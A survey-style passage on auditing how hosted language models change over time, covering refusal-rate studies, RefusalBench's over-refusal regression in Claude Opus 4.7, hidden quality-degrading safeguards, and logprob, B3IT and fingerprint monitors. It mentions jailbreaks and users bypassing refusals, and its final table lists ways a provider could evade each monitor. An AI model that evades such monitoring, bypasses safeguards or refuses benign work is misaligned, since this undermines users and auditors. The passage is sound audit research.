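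The evidence comes from a statistical model that predicts refusals from a request's text and a risk score. Adding the date changed the model's AUC, a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, by less than 0.001. This is close to the test that Budhathoki and colleagues use to decide whether a mechanism has changed. The test has a weakness here because a request's text can reveal its date. If one jailbreak template (wording meant to get round a model's restrictions) circulated only in March, the statistical model could link that template to refusals even if a stricter filter was the real reason. Rerunning November's requests in March would have shown whether the system itself had changed. About 93% of the conversations came from internet addresses that appear more than once, so a few heavy users may have caused much of the rise.

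### How much requests change in a year

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured such changes directly with a framework called LENS, using the first request and response from 479,000 English WildChat conversations dated April 2023 to May 2024. They grouped the conversations by time (12 consecutive periods of equal size), by user (eight groups, based on how early users joined and how often they wrote) and by region (nine, including California, Paris and Tokyo).

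Their most sensitive measure, MAUVE, turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares how two sets of requests are spread out. Scores range from near 0, when the sets hardly overlap, to 1, when they look alike. Random samples of the logs scored 0.96 against each other, while earlier and later requests averaged 0.54. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, hardly differed from its random baseline, so an operator who monitored only perplexity could have missed the change.

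Seegmiller and Preum also read 30 pairs of earlier and later requests. An early user typed "Make up sentences with this word: impartial", while a later one gave long instructions for writing image prompts, including formatting rules. The researchers deliberately picked pairs that showed the contrast, so the examples show the direction of the change but not its size.

To test whether the shift matters, they fine-tuned three small open models (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion) on one set of requests and the OpenAI models' responses. They then compared each one with an "oracle" model whose training data included the period, group or region being tested. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer to each of 100 new requests per setting.

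| What differed | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the mean of the three loss rates, not a 73% fall in quality. Without ties, two equally good models would each lose half of their comparisons. For time alone, the oracle won 54% of the comparisons that had a winner. This modest advantage tended to grow as the training data got older.

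The results for user groups and regions are much more lopsided, and the shift is probably not the only reason. Measured by MAUVE, the user groups resembled each other more than the periods did, yet the loss rate was twice as high for the user groups. In the tests over time, the two models shared much of their training data. For example, a model trained on periods 0 to 3 was compared with an oracle trained on periods 0 to 7, about half of whose data came from those same four periods. In the other tests, the oracle was trained only on the target group or region. Heavy users also reuse templates, so the oracle may have trained on near copies of the test requests. Seegmiller and Preum did not compare models trained on random samples, which would have shown how much of the gap appears without any shift.

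LENS is therefore good evidence that requests change substantially within a year, but weaker evidence of how much harm this does. It also compares two differently trained models on the same requests, whereas an operator usually has different requests in each period and perhaps a different model as well.

### Comparing refusals at equal risk

Kireyev's data can be used to compare three versions of GPT-4 on requests of similar risk. OpenAI's moderation model scores each request, and the riskiest tenth of requests across all the models in the study scored at least 0.571, a cutoff that is the same for every version.

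| Version | Period of the logs | Median risk score | Refused, all sampled requests | Refused, riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | April–June 2023 | 0.20 | 4.1% | 11% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (1106) | November 2023–March 2024 | 0.18 | 16.3% | 42% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (0125) | January–May 2024 | 0.12 | 9.3% | 26% |

At equal risk, refusals rose almost fourfold and then fell by more than a third. The overall refusal rates happen to put the versions in the same order, but an investigator could not have relied on them, because the 1106 version's rate was 8.4% in November and 25.4% in March even though the snapshot had not changed. The newer 0125 version, at 9.3%, looks slightly stricter than 1106 if compared with the November rate and far more lenient if compared with the March rate. Comparing requests with similar risk scores removes some of the difference in what people asked.

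Comparing versions within the same band of risk scores does not remove all of the difference in the requests they received. Requests with the same score can have nothing else in common. Kireyev gives the example of "Write a python code to destroy world" and a medical exam question about a facial nerve, which both scored about 0.012. The riskiest band is also wide, so one version may have received requests near 0.6 and another may have received requests near 0.9.

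RAW's main analysis shows how much a score can leave out. Kireyev tested whether refusals make people leave by comparing refused and answered requests to the same model. For Vicuna-33b, an open model, matching requests on score alone suggested that a refusal made people 33 percentage points less likely to write again. Matching them on text as well reduced the estimate to 13 points.

The scoring can change too. On 25 January 2024, OpenAI announced a new moderation model in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) and moved the existing aliases to it. An operator who scored requests as they arrived would have used different models before and after that date. Rescoring all the stored requests with a single version fixes this.

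Labelling errors are probably too small to explain the gap in refusal rates between versions. A second automated judge disputed between 4.5% and 11.7% of the refusals recorded for these three versions, and found refusals in at most 2% of the other responses. So the rise from 11% to 42% is strong evidence that the system changed, although the exact size of the change is uncertain.

Investigators could control the comparison better by using only January to March 2024, when the chatbot's logs contain both Turbo versions. They could also match near-identical requests across versions. Such requests do recur. For example, one asking for a cartoon episode about hypnosis appears ten times in the 1106 logs, and the model refused it nine times and answered it once. But matching leaves out unusual requests. Audits that put the same questions to every version don't need matching, though their questions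 may not resemble what users ask.

### The "lazy" GPT-4 of December 2023

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 was giving simplified answers and leaving tasks for them to finish. On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change was not intentional. One person reasonably asked whether users now expected more or were trying a wider range of tasks, but the test that attracted the most attention concerned a different input, the date.

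ChatGPT's system prompt included the current date. According to the "winter break" hypothesis, the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. Lynch, a software developer, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a system prompt dated in May and 477 times with one dated in December. The average response length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a 5% difference (p < 0.0000003).

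Others failed to reproduce the result. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that Lynch's test assumed the lengths were normally distributed when they were not, and found no significant difference with a more suitable test. BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes another attempt, which used 80 answers per month and got a p-value of about 0.089. Neither is decisive, because with 477 answers per group Lynch's test usually works even when the lengths are not normally distributed, and 80 per group gives only about a 56% chance of detecting an effect as large as Lynch's.

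The hypothesis explained the complaints poorly in any case. Some of them dated from November, and an answer can be 5% shorter without leaving a task unfinished. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the difference in length was small enough to be due to chance.

Later experiments suggest instead that the date acts as noise. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested nine models with the dates of 2024 in their system prompts. Accuracy on mathematics problems differed by up to 14 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates, but on multiple-choice questions there was no seasonal trend and no date was consistently better. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found that switching between two plausible dates changed a median 6.6% of test answers from right to wrong or the reverse, while overall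 accuracy moved by only about 2 points. These studies measured accuracy rather than effort, and used other models, so they do not directly refute Lynch. A replay should therefore use the date from the original prompt, or the changed date will cause some of the differences between versions.

In January 2024, OpenAI released the 0125 version of GPT-4 Turbo to reduce "laziness". This suggests that OpenAI thought the previous model was at least partly responsible. Its earlier statement had ruled out only a model update after 11 November, so the possible causes still included that day's update and changes to the software around the model. Lynch used one fixed task, so his test could not show whether users had started asking for different things.

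### When users adapt to the model

Users also react to the system, so a new model can change the requests that later appear in the logs. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured this in a randomised experiment on image generation. Participants had at least ten attempts to recreate a target image, using either DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which. Those with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the difference grew over successive attempts.

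The researchers then ran each group's prompts through both models. The table gives the change in similarity to the target image, compared with DALL-E 2 running the prompts written for it.

| | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Run on DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0020 |
| Run on DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues change the model first and then the prompts, and attribute about half of the improvement to each. Shapley's rule attributes about 70% to the model and 30% to the prompts. But the models were assigned at random, so the two groups wrote different prompts only because their models differed. The new model was therefore the root cause of the whole improvement, including the part that came through the prompts.

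The experiment covers a single session with image models, but people in Kireyev's text chat logs also reacted to refusals. Of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal, 58% retried or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to get round the refusal, for example through role play or threats. After an answer, only 6.5% of messages used such tactics. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model respond again, and it often wrote what it had just refused to write.

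Other users give up, and Kireyev estimates that a refusal from the 1106 version made users 13.4 percentage points less likely to send another message. A stricter model can therefore both prompt retries and drive away people who make risky requests, so the overall refusal rate may later rise or fall. Counting only the first request in each conversation removes some of the retries, but not those that users paste into a new conversation.

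Timing can help separate the two effects. Each person's first request after an update comes before they have had a chance to react to the new version. If refusals jump among those first requests, and the requests resemble earlier ones, adaptation to the update cannot be the reason. A change that builds up only as people return is harder to explain, because adaptation and an unrelated change in demand can look the same in the logs. An operator can distinguish these by giving the new version to a random half of users, since outside events affect both halves but only one half adapts to the new model.

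## GPT-4 in 2023 and later audits that repeat the same questions

Outsiders cannot give a new model to a random half of its users, but they can put a fixed set of questions to the same system at different times, or to different versions of it. Because the auditor sets P(x), any change in the refusal rate must come from the system or from chance. However, the pharmacy's customers ask different questions, so a ten-point rise on the audit could correspond to almost any change in refusals there. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

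### The March and June versions of GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the researchers already knew the models had been updated and only had to find out what had changed.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
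|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime (revised test) | 84% | 51% |
| Writes code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Answers sensitive questions | 21% | 5% |
| Answers sensitive questions with a jailbreak added | 78% | 31% |
| Answers opinion-poll questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers multi-step questions correctly as a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Chance does not explain the larger differences. The code test had only 50 problems and the sensitive set only 100 questions, but the drops were about five standard errors on the code test and three and a half on the sensitive questions. GPT-3.5 sometimes changed in the opposite direction. It answered 8% of the sensitive questions in June, up from 2%, and did much better on the prime-number questions.

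#### Primes

The prime-number result attracted the most attention but was the weakest. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 classified almost all of them as prime, and the June version classified almost all of them as composite. Neither version seemed to do the arithmetic. The March version would list the possible divisors, state that none worked, and classify the number as prime. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that nobody had shown a loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training,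 which is too expensive to repeat for each update. The cheaper fine-tuning that follows can easily change which answer the model gives by default.

Chen and colleagues added composites in their revision, and GPT-4 then scored 84% in March and 51% in June. If half the numbers were prime, a model that always answered "composite" would score 50%, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. The March result fits less well, because always answering "prime" would also score only 50%. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right too. The difficulty of the numbers may explain this, since Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every composite with a factor below 30, and a set that includes even numbers is much easier. The March version could probably reject obvious composites. The June version may have kept that ability, but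 a model that calls nearly everything composite would get the easy ones right with or without it.

Another test gives better evidence of what changed. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the "happy numbers" in a range (numbers that eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits). Without a request to reason step by step, the March version got 27% right and the June version 32%. With the request, they got 83.6% and 35.2%. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it gained little from being asked to reason, and on the mathematics tasks it often ignored that instruction.

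#### Code

The June version usually wrapped its code in the quotation marks that chat windows use to display code. The automatic judge on LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, treated them as part of the program and rejected it. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the March version had correct programs for 26 of 50 problems (52%) and the June version for 35 (70%). Chance could explain an improvement of that size, but only barely.

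They replied that the formatting still mattered, since the prompt had asked for code only and extra marks can break software that runs the output directly. They were right, but so were Narayanan and Kapoor in saying that the result did not show worse programming. A developer could have fixed the problem by adding a line to the harness to strip the marks.

The search agent's score also depended on format, but here the effect favoured the June version. In one March example, GPT-4 found the right answer, but the agent's harness could not parse the response and returned an error. Part of the rise from 1.2% to 37.8% may therefore be due to better formatting rather than better research.

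The study shows that the two versions behaved differently, but not which part of OpenAI's update caused the difference. Kapoor suggested in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that fine-tuning on fewer primes and more composites could have changed the default answer. Zou told the magazine it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general. Many users suspected that OpenAI had weakened the model to save money, but Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that the study did not claim this.

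### A fortnightly audit of refusals

Two dated snapshots show only how the model behaved before and after a change. Repeating the questions under one model name can also catch updates the provider never announces. For example, Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. The study found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

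Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman that repeats its questions every two weeks. It uses 3,121 Wikipedia pages to cover 421 social issues, most of them from the Pew Research Center's list of topics. The prompt is "repeat after me:" followed by the page. The system uses a fixed revision of every page, so later edits to Wikipedia cannot affect the results.

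In September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The rates differed widely between topics. On subjects that are sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

GPT-4.1 mentioned length in 69.8% of its refusals, even when the system had already retried with a shortened page. It refused an article on the persecution of Uyghurs for its length, but in more than 380 cases in the audit's data it repeated a longer article. Dai and colleagues sensibly do not take the stated reasons at face value. But a change in how GPT-4.1 handles long texts could raise its refusal rate on a topic even if its policy on that topic stayed the same.

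#### Israel and abortion

Refusal rates showed notable, unannounced rises on two topics. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's rose to 30% about a week later.

These percentages are based on at most ten pages per topic, so the rise on Israel amounts to four pages or fewer. GPT-5's rise on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The system sends each page only once per round, and GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on 173 pages over the whole study. An auditor who searches hundreds of topics for the largest jump will sometimes pick out noise.

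Dai and colleagues checked for this by running four pages 100 times each. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided the task in the other 12 responses. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. If "Abortion" had always had an 88% chance of refusal, it would have escaped refusal in two earlier rounds in a row only about 1.4% of the time, so GPT-4.1's refusals probably did increase. The evidence for GPT-5 is weaker, because it rests on single runs of two pages and the model had been out for less than a month. Dai and colleagues report no such reruns for the Israel pages.

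They suggest that political pressure may have caused both changes. Israel was in the news because of ceasefire negotiations, and the Texas legislature was debating a bill that allowed lawsuits against people who distribute abortion medication. The audit provides little evidence for or against this explanation. Each round takes about ten days and the next starts two weeks after the last, so a change can be dated only roughly, and Israel or abortion is in the news almost every fortnight. GPT-5's new refusals appear in results from 2 September, the day before the Texas bill passed, so they could be a response to the debate but not to the bill's passage.

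Neither GPT-5 nor OpenAI's separate moderation model refused more pages about Israel, which counts against a company-wide policy. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been testing a policy on one model. An unrelated update to GPT-4.1 would fit the evidence just as well, and they partly acknowledge this by mentioning randomness and other system updates as possible causes.

GPT-5's abortion refusals cited dosages and procedural details as the reason. If those details were the real cause, refusals should also have risen on pages about other medicines and procedures. If refusals rose only on the abortion pages, a policy on abortion becomes more plausible. Neither result would establish OpenAI's motive.

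Cost is the main reason for the single runs. One round costs about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, so running every page 100 times would cost thousands of dollars per model (monitors that use logprobs need far less text). Rerunning only the pages that changed, plus some that did not, is a reasonable compromise if the auditor also has repeated runs from before the change.

### Matched prompts and paired tests

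A small audit can still detect a change if it compares the same prompts one by one. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with computational biology. The requests form 47 groups of three, with nearly the same task applied to a harmless human protein (labelled benign), a protein from a dangerous microbe (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen (dual-use). Every model received each request five times with the same system prompt, and a panel of three other models classified the responses.

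The benchmark includes three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

| Share of responses refused | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To compare two versions, Weidener and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores every case where both versions refused or both answered. It looks only at the disagreements. Call b the number of cases where only the newer version refused, and c the number where only the older one did. If nothing changed, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

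χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, b and c were both 3, which gives 0.17. Between 4.6 and 4.7 they were 112 and 1, which gives 107.

Responses to the same prompt are not independent, so it is safer to count prompts than responses. Going by the majority of five responses to each prompt, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and no prompts changed in the other direction. If the changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 23 going the same way would be about one in four million.

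Pairing helps most when the change is small. If only six of the 141 prompts had switched, all from an answer to a refusal, the overall refusal rate would have risen by about 4 points. That is less than one standard error if an auditor treats the two sets of responses as unrelated. In the paired test, the probability of all six switching in the same direction by chance would be about 3%, low enough to justify a closer look.

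Of the 23 new refusals, 21 were for benign prompts and two for borderline ones. The refusal rate for dual-use prompts was already 100%, so it could not rise. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model tells dual-use prompts from benign ones with Youden's J, the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate. It fell from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.23 for Opus 4.7. They call the change a regression in calibration, which is a fair description for these prompts, but the score doesn't measure how the versions treat ordinary requests or determined attackers.

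#### Model or filter?

The test shows that requests sent to Opus 4.7 were refused more often, but not that the model's weights were the cause. Of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals in the main benchmark, 2,218 received the same reason code, which suggests a few standard messages rather than case-by-case decisions. When Weidener and colleagues tried other system prompts on a subset of the requests, the Claude models they tested still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt. Both findings are consistent with a filter in front of the model, though consistent training could also produce them. Recording whether each refusal came from a classifier, an input check or the model's own prose would help separate these causes.

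Weidener and colleagues also ran all three versions in the same month, which rules out the date as a cause. But Anthropic may have changed the filters on the older versions since their release, and an auditor would need stored responses from those earlier dates to check.

### The same model on the web and through the API

Most audits use the API, the interface that a provider offers to other companies' software, while most people use a website or an app. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) compared the two between October 2025 and February 2026 by asking models to rate the scientific credibility of three statements from 0 to 100. One presented an ethnonationalist argument about "genetic interests" as science. The others were a basic fact about evolution and a long-refuted theory of inheritance, and every model rated both about as expected.

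In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the ethnonationalist statement in all 15 runs on the website but gave it a score of 25 in all 20 runs through the API. Random variation is very unlikely to explain the difference, but the two setups differed in several ways. The API runs used temperature 0, while the website adds its own system prompt and settings, and perhaps its own filters. Sending the website's system prompt through the API would show whether the prompt alone was enough to cause the refusals.

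Results from the API and the website also differed for other models, and not always in the same direction. GPT-4.1 averaged 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15.0 and 35.7. An API audit can therefore miss or mismeasure what website users see. Dai and colleagues approximate ChatGPT by combining results from OpenAI's API models and its moderation model, but this leaves out anything else OpenAI adds to the website.

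Testing a model through both its website and its API can also help to locate a change. In late October 2025, xAI's Grok 4 gave scores between 10 and 92 on the web. By 8–11 November, they had settled at 70 to 75. The API average stayed at 24.8 throughout, so whatever changed was specific to the website. Scarso and colleagues mention that Elon Musk shared a post on 7 November about an update to Grok's system prompts. Their data suggest another possibility. Later that month, a different model, Grok 4 Fast, scored exactly 70 in all 20 of its API runs, so if xAI had started sending web users to that model, the scores would have changed in much the same way.

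Scarso and colleagues also report that refusals "eroded" in later versions. For Claude, they cite Opus 4.5 giving a score through the API and Opus 4.6 giving one on the web. But Opus 4.1 had never refused through the API, so only the web comparison shows a change. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs in November and 3 of 20 in February, and its successor refused in none of 20. Chance could explain the difference between the successor's result and the February one.

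### Weaker answers that a refusal count misses

A model can withhold help without refusing. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan. In April it responded, but with its own text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". Counting only refusals would make this look like an improvement, though the user didn't get the requested page in either month. In RefusalBench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview directly refused only 6.4% of the dual-use requests, but in another 64.3% it gave partial help that left out important parts.

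Those responses at least contain visible signs of what happened, but in June 2026 Anthropic announced a safeguard designed to leave none. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, first published on 9 June, described restrictions on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the software that trains them. The original wording, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user", survives in a quotation by the software developer Willison (2026). Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity (with "steering vectors") or using a small set of additional trained weights. Requests about cybersecurity or biology, by contrast, would openly go to a less powerful model.

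In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the developer Ready (2026) objected that a programmer who received bad advice could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Anthropic argued that the restriction avoided helping those most willing to break its terms of service, which already banned using Claude to build competing models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and later told the magazine that it would make the restriction visible. On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card to describe a safeguard that sends affected requests to an Opus model instead.

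The original safeguard would have been very hard for an outside audit to find. It affected 0.03% of traffic, so a random sample of 1,000 requests has only about a 26% chance of including at least one affected request, and the model would not have refused that request. An auditor would have to target the restricted subject and score the quality of the work, for example by running the model's code. Poor scores could still reflect a lack of skill, so a better test would pair each task with an equally difficult version that does not mention language models. If the model consistently did well on the reworded tasks and badly on the originals, lack of skill would be an unlikely explanation.

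## Hourly monitoring of hosted models and what providers disclose

Dai and colleagues' fortnightly audit of refusals would be far too expensive to run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost to about 14 cents a year per endpoint by tracking the model's token probabilities instead of measuring refusals or any other behaviour. They send the letter "x", ask for a single token in reply, and check whether the probabilities for that token have shifted.

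### One letter in, one token out

Some providers return logprobs for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens along with the token the model chose. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, for the same reasons that answers at temperature 0 do, so a monitor cannot treat every difference as a change. Chauvin and colleagues therefore collect N responses from each of two periods and average each token's logprob within each period. If a token is missing from one response's list, they give it the lowest logprob on that list. The test statistic is

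S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

where n is the number of different tokens that appeared, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are token i's average logprobs in the two periods. Suppose only two tokens appear. The first goes from −0.1 to −0.25 (a probability of about 90% falling to 78%) and the second from −2.4 to −1.6 (9% rising to 20%). The differences are 0.15 and 0.8, so S is 0.475.

A permutation test shows whether chance could produce so large a value. The monitor pools all 2N responses, splits them at random into two groups of N and recalculates S. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the original S.

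To compare this test with others, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them on as little as one extra conversation, deleting weights, or adding random noise to the weights.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
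| Model equality testing, which compares longer responses | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

AUC here measures how well each method distinguishes altered models from unaltered ones. The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the main advantage of logprob tracking over the algebra questions is its lower price. It was also much better at detecting some small changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions did so only when one in 16 was removed, and model equality testing only when half were. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than ordinary fine-tuning and alters the model much less.

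### Thirty-seven alarms in the field

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They couldn't check which alarms were correct, so they used a stricter rule. They compared each run of 24 hourly responses with the 24 before it, and raised an alarm only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The example above would not have set off an alarm, although the second token's probability more than doubled. The field study could therefore miss many of the small changes that the method detected on the benchmark.

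The rule flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The raw count overstates the difference because most of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models, but the companies serving those models also had a higher rate, about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Azure together. At the study's overall rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six flagged changes, so they seem to have been steadier.

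The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Without such details, the cause of an alarm remains uncertain. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a new system prompt can also trigger it. They recommend it as a cheap first check for deciding when to investigate further. Occasionally the data suggest a cause. On one endpoint run by the host Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

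An alarm can still help the pharmacy whose assistant began refusing more requests. At 0.86 changes a year, an endpoint has about a 1.6% chance of an alarm in any given week, so an alarm in the same week as the rise in refusals would be strong evidence that a change on the provider's side was involved. The absence of an alarm would be weaker evidence against this, because a stricter safety filter would probably still let the letter "x" through. The test can also miss a setting that shortens answers without affecting their first token.

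### Tests that need only the text

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs when Chauvin and colleagues asked for them. For the rest, an auditor has to work with the output text.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole passages. The auditor asks an endpoint to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia about ten times each, and does the same with a trusted copy of the model. The test then counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same character (or token). If both sources serve the same model, responses from different sources should match about as often as responses from the same source. The difference is

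MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where k is the number of matching positions, y and y′ are responses from the trusted copy, z and z′ are responses from the endpoint, and E is an average over many pairs. In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, the test had a median power of 77.4%. Its AUC of 0.670 on the altered models above does not contradict this, since many of those alterations were much smaller.

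In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models at nine companies, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11 as differing from Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test may be less dependable than these results suggest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's statistical power on smaller models stayed below 20%, and that differences in serving software could produce false results.

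#### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, go back to single tokens with a method called B3IT. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. If the two scores differ by Δ, the chance of choosing the higher-scoring token at temperature T is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

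When two answers have exactly the same score, the model has a 50% chance of picking either one. If an update moves the scores apart by 0.05, the chance of picking the higher-scoring answer rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to over 99% at a temperature of 0.01. At a low temperature, a tiny change to the model can therefore turn an even split into a nearly constant answer.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. This works because rounding and server noise make near-ties behave like ties. Finding one border input takes fewer than 1,500 requests for most endpoints. The auditor then collects 50 reference responses to each of five border inputs. Each later check needs only three new responses per input. On the benchmark of altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of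 $2.20 a year for hourly checks.

The researchers found border inputs for 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study, but the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules.

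#### Fingerprints and favourite numbers

B3IT needs new border inputs for each endpoint, and perhaps after each change. Stability Monitor, the system described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), instead uses the same prompts for every model. It makes 800 short requests per check and compares the meanings of the new responses with those of the old, much as MAUVE does for users' requests. In hourly tests, it caught a change of model, version, serving software or numerical precision at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

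*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes an audit of relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could defraud customers by substituting a cheaper one. The auditor asks the model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and these patterns differ between models. The auditor asks each of five questions 50 times and compares the answer counts with those from 1,000 stored responses per question from a trusted endpoint. The test clearly separated 16 models from one another, including several from the same family.

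This audit can also suggest which model replaced the advertised one. In simulations with only five responses per question, it identified the substitute 98% of the time. But the substitute was always one of the 15 candidates the auditor had already tested, and a real relay might use a model outside that set.

#### Cost and evasion

| Test | What it detects | Reported cost | How a provider could evade it |
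|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Very small changes to the model or its serving | $0.14 a year, hourly | Withhold logprobs or refuse one-token requests |
| Model equality testing | Compression, watermarks, fine-tuning, substitution | Under $1 per audit | Send only some requests to the other model |
| B3IT | Very small changes, without logprobs | $2.20 a year, hourly | Hide the start of the model's reasoning |
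| Stability Monitor | New versions, serving software or precision | 800 short requests per check | Recognise the fixed prompts |
| Relay audit | A different model behind the same name | $0.003–0.048 per audit | Recognise the questions and send them to the real model |

A provider that recognises the test requests can defeat any of these methods by answering them with the original model. A request that sends only the letter "x" every hour may be easy to recognise, because few ordinary customers do this. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider would risk its reputation by switching models in this way, since other tests could expose the inconsistency.

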